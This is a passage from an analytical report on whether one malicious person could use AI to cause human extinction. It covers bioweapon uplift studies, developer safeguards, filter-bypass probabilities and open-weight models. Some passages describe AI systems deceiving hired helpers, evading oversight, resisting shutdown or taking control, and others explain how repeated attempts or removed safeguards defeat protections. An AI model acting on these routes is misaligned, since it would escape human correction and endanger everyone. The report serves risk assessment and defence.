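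This question excludes systemic harm. Suppose a terrorist makes a limited attack with a biological weapon, governments respond by restricting research, and scientists then lack the knowledge to stop a natural pandemic. The terrorist would have contributed to the disaster without trying to kill everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman also worry about overreaction, such as a state hurriedly removing the safeguards from a powerful AI system to hunt terrorists.

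They judge the likelihood to be extremely low, though not zero, in the near to medium term for all three pathways. A direct attack would take expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, or even one with a state sponsor. However, they call their ratings preliminary and name AI among the advances that could lower the barriers considerably. They reached this conclusion in 2023, and even if it was right then, it could cease to hold as AI improves.

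### RAND's attempt to find a counterexample

Vermeer's team at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

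The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. In Scientific American, Vermeer explains that even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter.

The result for pathogens was less clear. As quoted in The Sociable, the report could not determine whether they present a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Vermeer gives the danger more weight in his article, calling pandemics a plausible extinction threat, though he still sees isolated communities as the main reason to expect survivors.

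The team also considered geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Vermeer thinks people could survive if ordinary climate change accelerated, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But the report describes deliberate heating with far more powerful greenhouse gases as "a true extinction threat" that might falsify the hypothesis. The gases would have to be made secretly on a vast industrial scale, and the team was unsure how AI would be instrumental in this. The threat is a reason to monitor such chemicals, but it has little bearing on a lone actor, who does not control an industry.

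According to the team, an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over the physical systems involved;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Its attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. A malicious person can supply the objective just by giving an instruction, but does not automatically supply any of the other three.

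RAND did not consider extinction plausible in any of the three scenarios unless someone was deliberately seeking it. That is reassuring about accidents, but it makes malice a larger share of the remaining risk. If an estimate already assumes that the attacker wants to kill everyone, it cannot also count the need for intent as a reason that extinction is unlikely.

The study does not show that the risk is small. Its hypothesis concerns threats that are *conclusively* capable of causing extinction, so a scenario with a 5% chance of killing everyone could be consistent with it. The three scenarios may also omit some threats. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a system much more intelligent than RAND's researchers would have no reason to use only methods they thought of. This is a fair criticism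 of any claim to have covered every possibility, but it does not help estimate how likely the possibilities that RAND missed are.

### Engineered disease and the missing argument

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that engineered diseases could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He accepts that natural diseases are very unlikely to do so. In his view, the fossil record rules out a natural extinction risk above 0.1% per century, because humans and similar species have lasted so long. Medieval plagues killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions they struck, but civilisation there recovered.

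Ord worries that this record is a poor guide to diseases that people design. Biotechnology is improving fast, and the cost of reading a genome has fallen by a factor of 10,000 since 2007. He argues that as techniques spread from a few specialists to many people, those people are more likely to include someone with malign intent. He also cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists at its height. From this and other evidence, he estimates a one in thirty chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the figure as a probability of extinction, but Ord's "existential catastrophe" also covers a permanent collapse that some people survive.

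Thorstad goes through Ord's case step by step and finds no argument that supports a risk so high. Faster progress and wider access do not show that the tools will ever be good enough to kill everyone. Thorstad quotes an expert who says the Soviet programme ran for twenty years without producing a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. A thousand-page report on risky laboratory research, commissioned by the American government, covered outbreaks with up to 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity, and did not mention existential risk. Ord asks what will happen when people like the members of Aum Shinrikyo can create a global pandemic. Thorstad replies that this question is not an argument for a high risk. Aum did not want human extinction, and a group that did would still need the means to cause it.

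Some of Thorstad's evidence is weaker than it looks. Soviet scientists wanted weapons for use in war, and Ord himself says there is no evidence that they tried to threaten all of humanity. Their failure to build a useful military weapon is therefore only indirect evidence about an attacker who does not care who dies. Thorstad also quotes Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expect any biological terrorism to be crude and to kill far fewer people than popular scenarios suggest. They are probably right about the typical attack, but extinction would come from a very unusual one, and their forecast is compatible with a wide range of probabilities for such an attack.

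Readers of Thorstad's post raised two further objections. He had argued that 10,000 repetitions of the COVID-19 pandemic would not produce a single existential catastrophe. One reader replied that the right comparison is 10,000 different pandemics, some of which might be far more lethal. The second objection was that Thorstad relies on studies that found little support for alarm about amateur biology, but Ord's estimate runs to 2100, and nobody can yet have empirical evidence about what amateurs will be able to do in 2085.

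Both objections show that current evidence is compatible with a high risk, but neither is evidence that the risk is high. Nor does either answer Thorstad's main complaint, that Ord has not justified his estimate of one in thirty. However, Thorstad's criticism also applies to very low estimates. He remarks in passing that a terrorist attack causing extinction is "astronomically unlikely on priors", in a passage about probabilities as small as one in 10^50. He gives no argument there for a probability that small, and how unlikely an unprecedented event seems in advance depends heavily on what it is compared with.

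Someone who knew of a credible way for one person to kill everyone would have good reason to keep it private, since publishing it could help an attacker. The lack of detailed public arguments is therefore weaker evidence against the risk than it would be in most fields. But outsiders also can't check a claim that the danger is too risky to describe, and someone could make that claim whether or not the danger existed.

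In December 2024, a year after Thorstad's post, a group of leading biologists issued a warning that did include a specific mechanism. They called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. They thought the defences of humans, animals and plants would probably fail to recognise such bacteria, and warned of a risk "of unprecedented scope and scale". A threat to plants and animals as well as people would weaken some of the usual reasons for expecting survivors.

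The warning partly answers Thorstad's complaint that proponents of high risk rarely say what the danger is. But it is a prediction about organisms that nobody has made, so no experiment has tested how they would behave in the wild. It also concerns what an entire research field might achieve, and a lone actor is very unlikely to succeed before the field does. That protection would weaken if researchers went ahead and published their results, which is a reason to call for a halt early.

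ÓhÉigeartaigh's judgement falls between Ord's and Thorstad's. He does not rule out extinction from engineered biology, but he considers it most plausible in combination with other factors, and calls extinction "a very high bar" even when several catastrophes coincide. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* argues for concern, but distinguishes a pandemic that kills more than half of the world's people from one that kills everyone, and says only that the second is possible. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that the most serious warnings rest on limited evidence, which is why informed people continue to disagree. On the public evidence, it would be overconfident to put the probability that a successful attack causes human extinction at zero or near one.

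### An AI system as the weapon

A person could also give the whole task to an autonomous AI system, instead of just using AI for help. The user of ChaosGPT tried to do this. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider a future version in which terrorists use an artificial superintelligence, a system that is better than humans at every cognitive task. In 2023, they put the immediate risk at zero because nobody had built one. Once one exists, they expect the risk to depend on what it takes to run. If it needs a huge data centre, terrorists would struggle to get access to one, although a radicalised employee might already have it. If a laptop and an internet connection are enough, many more people could use it.

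An AI system of this kind would remove some of the limits on a lone person and leave others in place.

| Limit on a lone person | Would a highly capable AI remove it? |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Largely |
| Giving up before the work is finished | Yes, if the system keeps pursuing its instructions |
| Needing colleagues who share the motive | For planning, yes; physical work would still need people or machines |
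| The attacker's arrest or death | Possibly, if nobody could shut the system down |
| Dependence on power, communications and repairs | No, unless machines could do all the maintenance |
| Other people noticing and responding | No |
| The variety of places and conditions in which people live | No |

An AI system that cannot do physical work itself might hire or deceive people who do not want to kill anyone, but each of them might become suspicious and go to the police.

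Sustaining the attack is a greater obstacle to extinction. Vermeer argues that killing everyone would take further action after society had begun to collapse. A lone human could hardly do this while depending on the same failing society as everyone else. According to The Sociable's summary of the report, if enough people died, the infrastructure that today's AI systems need would almost certainly shut down too, since nobody would be left to run the power stations and data centres. The attacker would then lose their AI while some people were still alive.

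That would change if robots could maintain the whole system. RAND considers generally capable robots necessary for an AI to act without human help, and the Existential Risk Observatory replies that they may not be far away. But there would have to be enough of them to mine, manufacture, repair and generate power without people. By then, humans would already have handed over much of their control to machines, so one person's instruction would be only a small part of what made extinction possible.

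### From misuse to loss of control

The Existential Risk Observatory objects more broadly to RAND's approach. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that taking control of humanity would be much easier than killing everyone directly. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The essay gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million people. An AI system, or a group of people directing one, might likewise take control by force or persuasion while killing relatively few people, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

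The argument identifies a real gap in RAND's three scenarios, which count the people a particular method would kill but leave out what a ruler could do afterwards. A commenter on the essay replied that this changes the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of killing. The historical comparison is also less helpful than it looks. The Dutch surrendered after 1,150 deaths because an invading army was threatening to kill more, and because they expected most people to live. People who knew that their ruler intended to kill all of them would have no reason to give in, so an omnicidal actor, unlike a would-be dictator, would have to conceal the aim until resistance was hopeless.

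But taking control would remove some of the protections that survivors have after a sudden attack. People could not easily hide, organise or develop countermeasures under a government that controlled everything and was in no hurry. If one person can take control at all, someone who succeeded could be much more likely to cause extinction than someone who carried out a single attack. The difficulty is in taking control, because that person would need an AI system powerful enough to overcome every government on Earth before anyone else had a system that could resist it.

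Such a system does not appear to exist. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, in ways that resemble the rogue systems people fear. These incidents are evidence that parts of the pathway can occur, but none required the ability to defeat all of humanity at once.

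Researchers divide misuse from loss of control in different ways. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* uses "misuse" for catastrophes that result from human decisions and "accident" for cases where an AI system with its own aims takes over the world. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) groups accidents with misuse and treats AI systems that adopt goals contrary to human interests as a separate pathway. Sienicki and Sienicki describe harmful human use and autonomous misalignment as distinct pathways that can interact. Adding one source's figure for misuse to another's figure for loss of control could therefore count the same catastrophe twice.

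A useful test of whether a malicious individual caused the extinction is whether it would have happened without that person's instruction. If an AI system obeyed an order to kill everyone and would otherwise have been harmless, the person caused the extinction. If the system would soon have killed everyone anyway, the person affected only the timing. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as when a system receives a limited order to do harm and goes far beyond what the person wanted. That case would not meet the definition used here, because nobody intended extinction at the start.

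Even if someone deliberately used an AI system to kill everyone, humanity as a whole would have lost control of it. To succeed despite all opposition, the system would have to be one that no government could stop, and perhaps one that the attacker could not stop either if they changed their mind. Making AI systems obey their users more reliably would reduce the danger from systems with aims of their own, but it would not stop a user who wants everyone dead and could give that user a more dependable weapon.

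## How much does AI help, and how much do safeguards take back?

A lone actor today would use AI mainly as an adviser. Uplift is the difference that this advice makes to the person's chance of success. To measure it, researchers have to compare people who have AI with people who have only earlier tools, such as a search engine. Without that comparison, they can show that a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but not whether people could have found the same information without it.

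*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four early studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. In one, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that language models would make very dangerous pathogens widely accessible. But every student had a chatbot, so there was no group without one for comparison. RAND later compared people with and without a language model, using 45 participants, and OpenAI did the same with 100. Neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but didn't publish enough detail for readers to tell whether chance could explain it.

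Which users gain most from AI also depends on whether uplift is measured in relative or absolute terms. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% and an expert's from 40% to 50%. The novice's chance triples while the expert's grows by a quarter, but the expert gains ten percentage points and the novice gains two. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar point about states, which may gain less from AI in relative terms but more in absolute terms. It therefore recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

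### Why a test score is not uplift

Developers often test AI models without a human user. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when experiments go wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it. Novices using AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices may have used older models, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, they probably got less from the AI than they could have. An untrained person may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer.

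Scale Labs ran the study of novices together with university researchers and SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the virology test. Non-experts with AI beat trained experts on several tests, and they consistently beat people who had only internet search. AI helped them answer hard questions, but someone who can answer a question about an experiment may still be unable to carry it out.

Test scores used to be more useful for ruling out danger, because a model that did worse than experts probably couldn't replace one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that models now outperform experts on most of these tests, so developers can no longer rely on the tests alone to rule out danger. A high score still doesn't establish that a model is dangerous.

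### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on how much AI helps in practice is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly split 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one group of 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that check conversations for dangerous content.

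The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks used a harmless virus to model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure of success was completing a core sequence of three tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
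| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Met the attendance requirement | 64 of 77 (83%) | 64 of 76 (84%) |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the core sequence, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Its success rate was 0.79 times the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

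So few people finished that the trial could detect only a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the specialists and superforecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

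Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in an extra analysis. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they estimated a probability of about 86% that the effect was positive. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A small benefit therefore seems more likely than none.

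The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to hide what they were doing, so a novice attempting a real attack alone would probably succeed less often at the whole project. On the other hand, the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. METR suggests that someone more practised might get more out of the same models, but participants who used AI more heavily did not do noticeably better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

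METR notes that developers released four new frontier models during the trial, and current models are more capable than any the participants used. An estimate for 2026 therefore shouldn't use 1.4 as the current level of uplift.

### Did the novices lack skill or good advice?

Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND tried to measure how much this mattered by going through the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with AI.

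One difficult task began with a choice that participants could make on a computer, before any practical work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this point, notebooks show that only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate for the practical part was 41%. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, which put the rate at 21% and made a lack of practical skill appear to have stopped most of the others. But many people had asked for the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones.

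If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is probably an overestimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, better advice could have helped a substantial number of participants. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. A new trial would probably find more uplift than the old one, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models.

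Even a large effect in such a trial would not raise the overall risk by the same factor. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* considered a future repeat in which AI made novices five times as successful. They thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double given such a result. The smaller increase is plausible because people other than novices might also cause an outbreak, and causing one would take more than laboratory work.

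### How much of the barrier is practical skill?

Peppin and colleagues argue that access to information is only an early stage of a biological attack, which also requires specialist training, equipment and materials. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access, roughly a third of the number Righetti later gave. At the end of 2024, they concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biology, but they left open what future models might do.

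Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the odds of a successful attack would remain extremely low even if AI helped with some of the steps. In Olvera's example, an attack takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, so the whole attack has less than a 1% chance.

That depends on how many steps AI helps with, and how much. If it made three of the seven steps certain to work, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 6%. If it multiplied the chance of success at every step by 1.4, as Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task, the overall chance would be about 8%. But they found no sign that the benefit multiplies in this way. They estimated a factor of 1.3 for completing the whole core sequence, slightly less than for a single task, possibly because the hardest task largely determined who finished.

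In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak reply to the sceptics by separating kinds of practical skill. People can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or within weeks on their own, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. Jia and colleagues say that critics make the barrier look higher than it is by treating these skills as one. American universities awarded about 131,500 biology degrees in 2022, so basic laboratory skill is not rare. Jia and colleagues consider expert judgement a real obstacle for novices, but say that the simplest kinds of misuse don't require it.

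The trial partly supports both sides. Researchers had expected the cell-growing task to be hard because people usually learn the skills from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Still, over 93% of each group failed to complete the core sequence, even in a fully equipped laboratory.

For extinction in particular, the sceptics have the stronger case. Jia and colleagues are writing about the simplest route to a dangerous outcome, but someone trying to kill everyone would probably have to do something nobody has done before, and would run into failures that no manual describes. Solving those problems takes the kind of judgement that Jia and colleagues accept is slow to acquire.

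### What developers and governments have found in 2026 models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's assessments, explains that a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain a weapon and use it. The weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage, but it need not be new. CB-2 covers help with new weapons.

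In June 2026, Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic made the same judgment about Claude Opus 5. It also treated the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1, and gave it the same protections as Opus 5.

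Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out their models helping people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. These decisions were partly precautionary, and they don't show that anyone has seen a novice succeed.

CB-2 is the more important threshold for estimating extinction risk. Known weapons would very likely leave survivors, so a model that helps people make them adds more to the risk of mass murder than to the risk of extinction. Anthropic's concern about new weapons is mainly about well-resourced teams. MCNAIR, which reviewed the evidence published for the more recent Mythos 5.1, explains that the CB-2 tests check whether a model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 could not give a well-resourced team the extremely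 specialised expertise it would need. If that is right, the model is unlikely to give that expertise to someone working alone.

Britain's AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria, according to Hindustan Times. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which specialists who test AI products say several widely available chatbots gave them detailed and dangerous answers. The companies replied that this information was already public and did not enable real-world harm.

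That reply is less reassuring than it sounds. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that receiving all the information in one answer is very different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". To measure how much the difference matters, researchers have to compare people who use AI with people who use a search engine.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, made that comparison on a large scale in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They asked 527 non-experts to plan an attack on paper with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. One group had a search engine, another had an unreleased AI model, and a third planned without AI and then used it to improve their plans. In every scenario except the nuclear one, participants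 played a lone attacker with a budget of $7,500. The experts who graded the plans did not know which participants had used AI.

The graders judged the AI's instructions to be at expert level in 19% of the biological plans and up to 69% of the others. But only the radiological plans met the standard for "material uplift", which required a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the grading scale for both new and revised plans. The biological plans showed the least uplift. The graders' lowest average estimate was a 2.6% chance that an AI-assisted biological plan would cause at least 100 casualties.

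The AI therefore helped most with a kind of weapon that has no real chance of killing everyone. The probabilities are experts' opinions of written plans that nobody carried out. The standard for material uplift was also demanding, so a model could fall short of it and still help somewhat. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer simulations and laboratory trials, so these results can't simply replace the 1.4 from Hong and colleagues.

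### Which parts of the estimate could AI change?

All these studies mainly concern knowledge and planning, which affect how many people can launch an attack. As Transformer points out, people with the motive for a biological attack rarely have the expertise and resources for it, and AI could narrow that gap.

AI could also make people more persistent, since fewer give up when the work is shorter. The trial showed little sign that chatbots have this effect. In each group, 64 participants met the attendance requirement, and both groups reported similar frustration. But the researchers paid participants by the hour, which gave everyone a reason to keep coming. An AI agent that did most of the work itself would probably make more difference.

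AI's effect on what people want is the hardest to estimate. Varga argues that an agreeable chatbot could strengthen a grievance, but a chatbot could also object or encourage someone to get help. A harmful effect far too rare to show up in any study could outweigh a large, easily measured benefit. Suppose that eight people in the world want everyone dead and that everyone uses a chatbot. If chatbots dissuaded four of the eight but persuaded one in a billion of everybody else, the number who want everyone dead would rise from eight to twelve.

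### Safeguards as a term in the estimate

Safeguards can prevent people from getting AI's help, or prevent them from using it. If p₀ is a person's chance of success without AI, p₁ is their chance with full help from AI, and q is the probability that they get past the safeguards, their overall chance is:

p₀ + q(p₁ − p₀)

Suppose AI would raise someone's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and safeguards stop nine people in ten from getting its help. The average chance is then 0.19%. Perfect safeguards would reduce it to 0.1% but no further, because people would still be able to do what they could without AI.

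The simplest safeguard is for the model itself to refuse. Developers also add classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how the previous version, Fable 5, already passed a broad range of biological questions to a weaker model.

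Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers strict, and acknowledges that they sometimes block harmless requests as a result. Most people who ask about dangerous diseases are students, doctors or researchers, so stricter filters inconvenience many legitimate users for each attacker they stop. This gives companies a commercial reason to relax the filters.

Testing suggests that safeguards can reduce uplift. After Amazon added protections to its model, Gupta and colleagues repeated their tests and found that the model no longer exceeded any of their thresholds. But Scale Labs reports that refusals seemed to hinder novices very little in its study, and SFist quotes one expert who compared current protections to a "flimsy wooden fence". Companies update their safeguards often, so these findings don't give a lasting value for q.

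### Many attempts

A filter that blocks nearly every attempt can still fail if there are enough attempts. If it blocks each one independently with probability b, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − bⁿ.

| Share of attempts blocked | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

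The calculation is the same whether one person tries 100 times or 100 people try once. A developer should judge a filter by how it performs against someone who keeps trying. The chance that it fails at least once also depends on how many people try.

Detection works the other way, because each extra attempt gives the company another chance to notice. If it detects 5% of attempts, the chance that someone makes 100 attempts without being noticed is 0.6%. To combine the two effects, suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, and each blocked attempt has a 5% chance of leading someone to stop the person for good. The chance of getting through before being stopped is:

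0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

Without detection, a person who kept trying would eventually succeed. One answer is rarely enough for an attack. If the person needed ten separate answers, each with the same 17% chance, the chance of getting all ten would be about two in a hundred million.

Real attempts are not fully independent. If a filter reliably recognises a dangerous question, asking it again will not help, so the table overstates the risk. If the filter has a flaw that affects many users, many of them may get through at once. The ten answers in the example would then no longer be ten separate obstacles, and the result of two in a hundred million would be far too low.

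Detection is also useful only if someone acts on it. A company can close an account, which removes one source of help, or tell the police, who may be able to stop the person. Before the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI closed the shooter's account but did not tell the police. Keeping records for longer makes patterns easier to see, and Zvi notes that people who use Fable 5 have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

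Companies have so many innocent users that it is hard to pick out the dangerous ones. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning mass murder. A detector that caught 99% of the planners and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would flag about ten planners and 100,000 innocent people. The police could not investigate them all, so the company would need further checks before referring anyone, and each check could miss a real planner.

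### What open-weight models change

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer then can't close their account, strengthen the safeguards later or detect misuse by reading their conversations. Users can also remove many of the safeguards that come with the model, so refusals offer much less protection.

The best freely available model therefore limits what safeguards on other models can achieve. In the earlier example, unrestricted use of the best AI gave someone a 1% chance of success, and safeguards that stopped nine people in ten reduced the average chance to 0.19%. If an open-weight model without safeguards already gave each person a 0.7% chance, the same safeguards would reduce the average only to 0.73%, because they would block only the small amount of extra help that the better model provides.

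Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability, safeguards prevented 90% of its misuse, and an open-weight model gained the same ability four months later, the safeguards would prevent only about 30% of the misuse over the first year. The lag could be longer for biology than for general ability, and some would-be attackers would have to wait longer because large models need expensive hardware, but a few months' delay can't provide lasting protection.

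Four months is also too short for careful testing. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it nearly six months later, after more than a year of work by a dedicated team. METR argues that a company can reasonably release a closed model during a long trial, because it can tighten the safeguards if the results are bad. That argument fails for a model that people have already downloaded, because the company can no longer change the safeguards on their copies.

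Before releasing a model it can't recall, a developer may ask how much the model would add to what people can already get. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such test, in which 20 people without expertise were asked to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus using either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped novices, but the evidence doesn't support this. Reflection notes that the result was not statistically significant, and a study of 20 people could easily miss a large effect. Comparing two AI models also can't show how much either helps beyond what a search engine provides.

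Measuring each release against the last one can also hide a large total increase in risk. If every new open-weight model made success 10% more likely than the previous one did, each release would look like a small change, but ten of them together would make success 2.6 times as likely. To notice the increase, developers would need to compare every release with the same baseline, such as people with only internet search.

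Other safeguards still work when someone uses an open-weight model. Moving from planning to physical work requires equipment and materials, and suppliers can check orders and customers whatever software the buyer used. Neighbours, colleagues and police may also notice something suspicious. As open-weight models improve, the estimate will depend more on these safeguards and less on whether a chatbot refuses to answer.

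## What does a full estimate come to?

Righetti's estimate of how AI could help a lone attacker is the fullest one publicly available, and it is the source of the head counts and attempt rates used so far. He built it to turn the results of AI tests into a level of risk, so that companies and governments can decide which safeguards are worth their cost. It covers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to cause an epidemic. He counts an attempt as successful if the epidemic kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Extending the estimate to human extinction therefore requires at least one more term, for which he gives no value.

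### The six terms

The model multiplies six quantities. The product of the first three is the number of people who could carry out an attack. Multiplying by the next two gives the yearly chance of an epidemic, and multiplying by the sixth gives the expected number of deaths a year.

| Term | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | His rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
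| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Low |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% | Medium |
| Attempts per million person-years | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Low |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

The head counts come mostly from education statistics. About 435,000 Americans earn a science degree each year, and Righetti multiplies this by 25 graduating classes. He uses 25 rather than the 45 classes still of working age because older classes were smaller and skills fade. He then multiplies by 0.6, the share with enough money, and by 3.5 to scale from the US to the world. This gives about 23 million, which he rounds to 20 million.

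Laboratory success is the chance that someone could do the technical work in a working laboratory if nobody tried to stop them. This already accounts for how long people usually keep trying. Some of the experts he interviewed thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could manage.

Operational success is the chance that a person who can do the technical work would also succeed in the real world without being caught. Nobody has measured this either, so Righetti bases his bounds on other difficult crimes. His lower bound is 6%, the share of plots against American presidents that injured the target (two of 32), and his upper bound is 78%, the share of elaborate heists that succeeded (18 of 23).

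The estimated number of deaths is based on natural epidemics, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million. The evidence for it is good only in that historians have counted many epidemics. None was deliberate, and someone trying to kill as many people as possible might kill more or fewer than a natural epidemic does.

### The results, with and without AI

Righetti is unsure of every term, so he runs a simulation that picks a random value for each term from a plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The median result is a 0.15% chance of an epidemic each year, or about one every 670 years, and 90% of results fall between 0.02% and 1.4%. The expected number of deaths is about 2,000 a year.

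He then imagines an AI system, which he calls "AI Lab & Ops Coach", that crosses two thresholds. It raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding laboratory task, and it helps people write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. He assumes that laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% for biologists, from 1% to 11% for science graduates and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. He also doubles the attempt rate for the two less trained groups.

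He leaves operational success unchanged, even though the AI would coach people on operations, because he thinks two effects roughly cancel. The AI would make planning easier, but the people who reached the required laboratory skill only with its help would be less talented on average than the few who can succeed without it.

With these changes and no added safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths rise to about 14,000 a year.

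The scenario is hypothetical, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no such gain. In discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts repeatedly said that testing lags behind what AI systems can do. A system could therefore cross the thresholds some time before anyone shows that it has.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They gave a range for each term, saw the overall result calculated from those ranges, and could give a different overall estimate if they didn't believe it. Their median annual estimate was 0.1% without AI assistance (range 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% in the AI scenario (range 0.1% to 3.3%).

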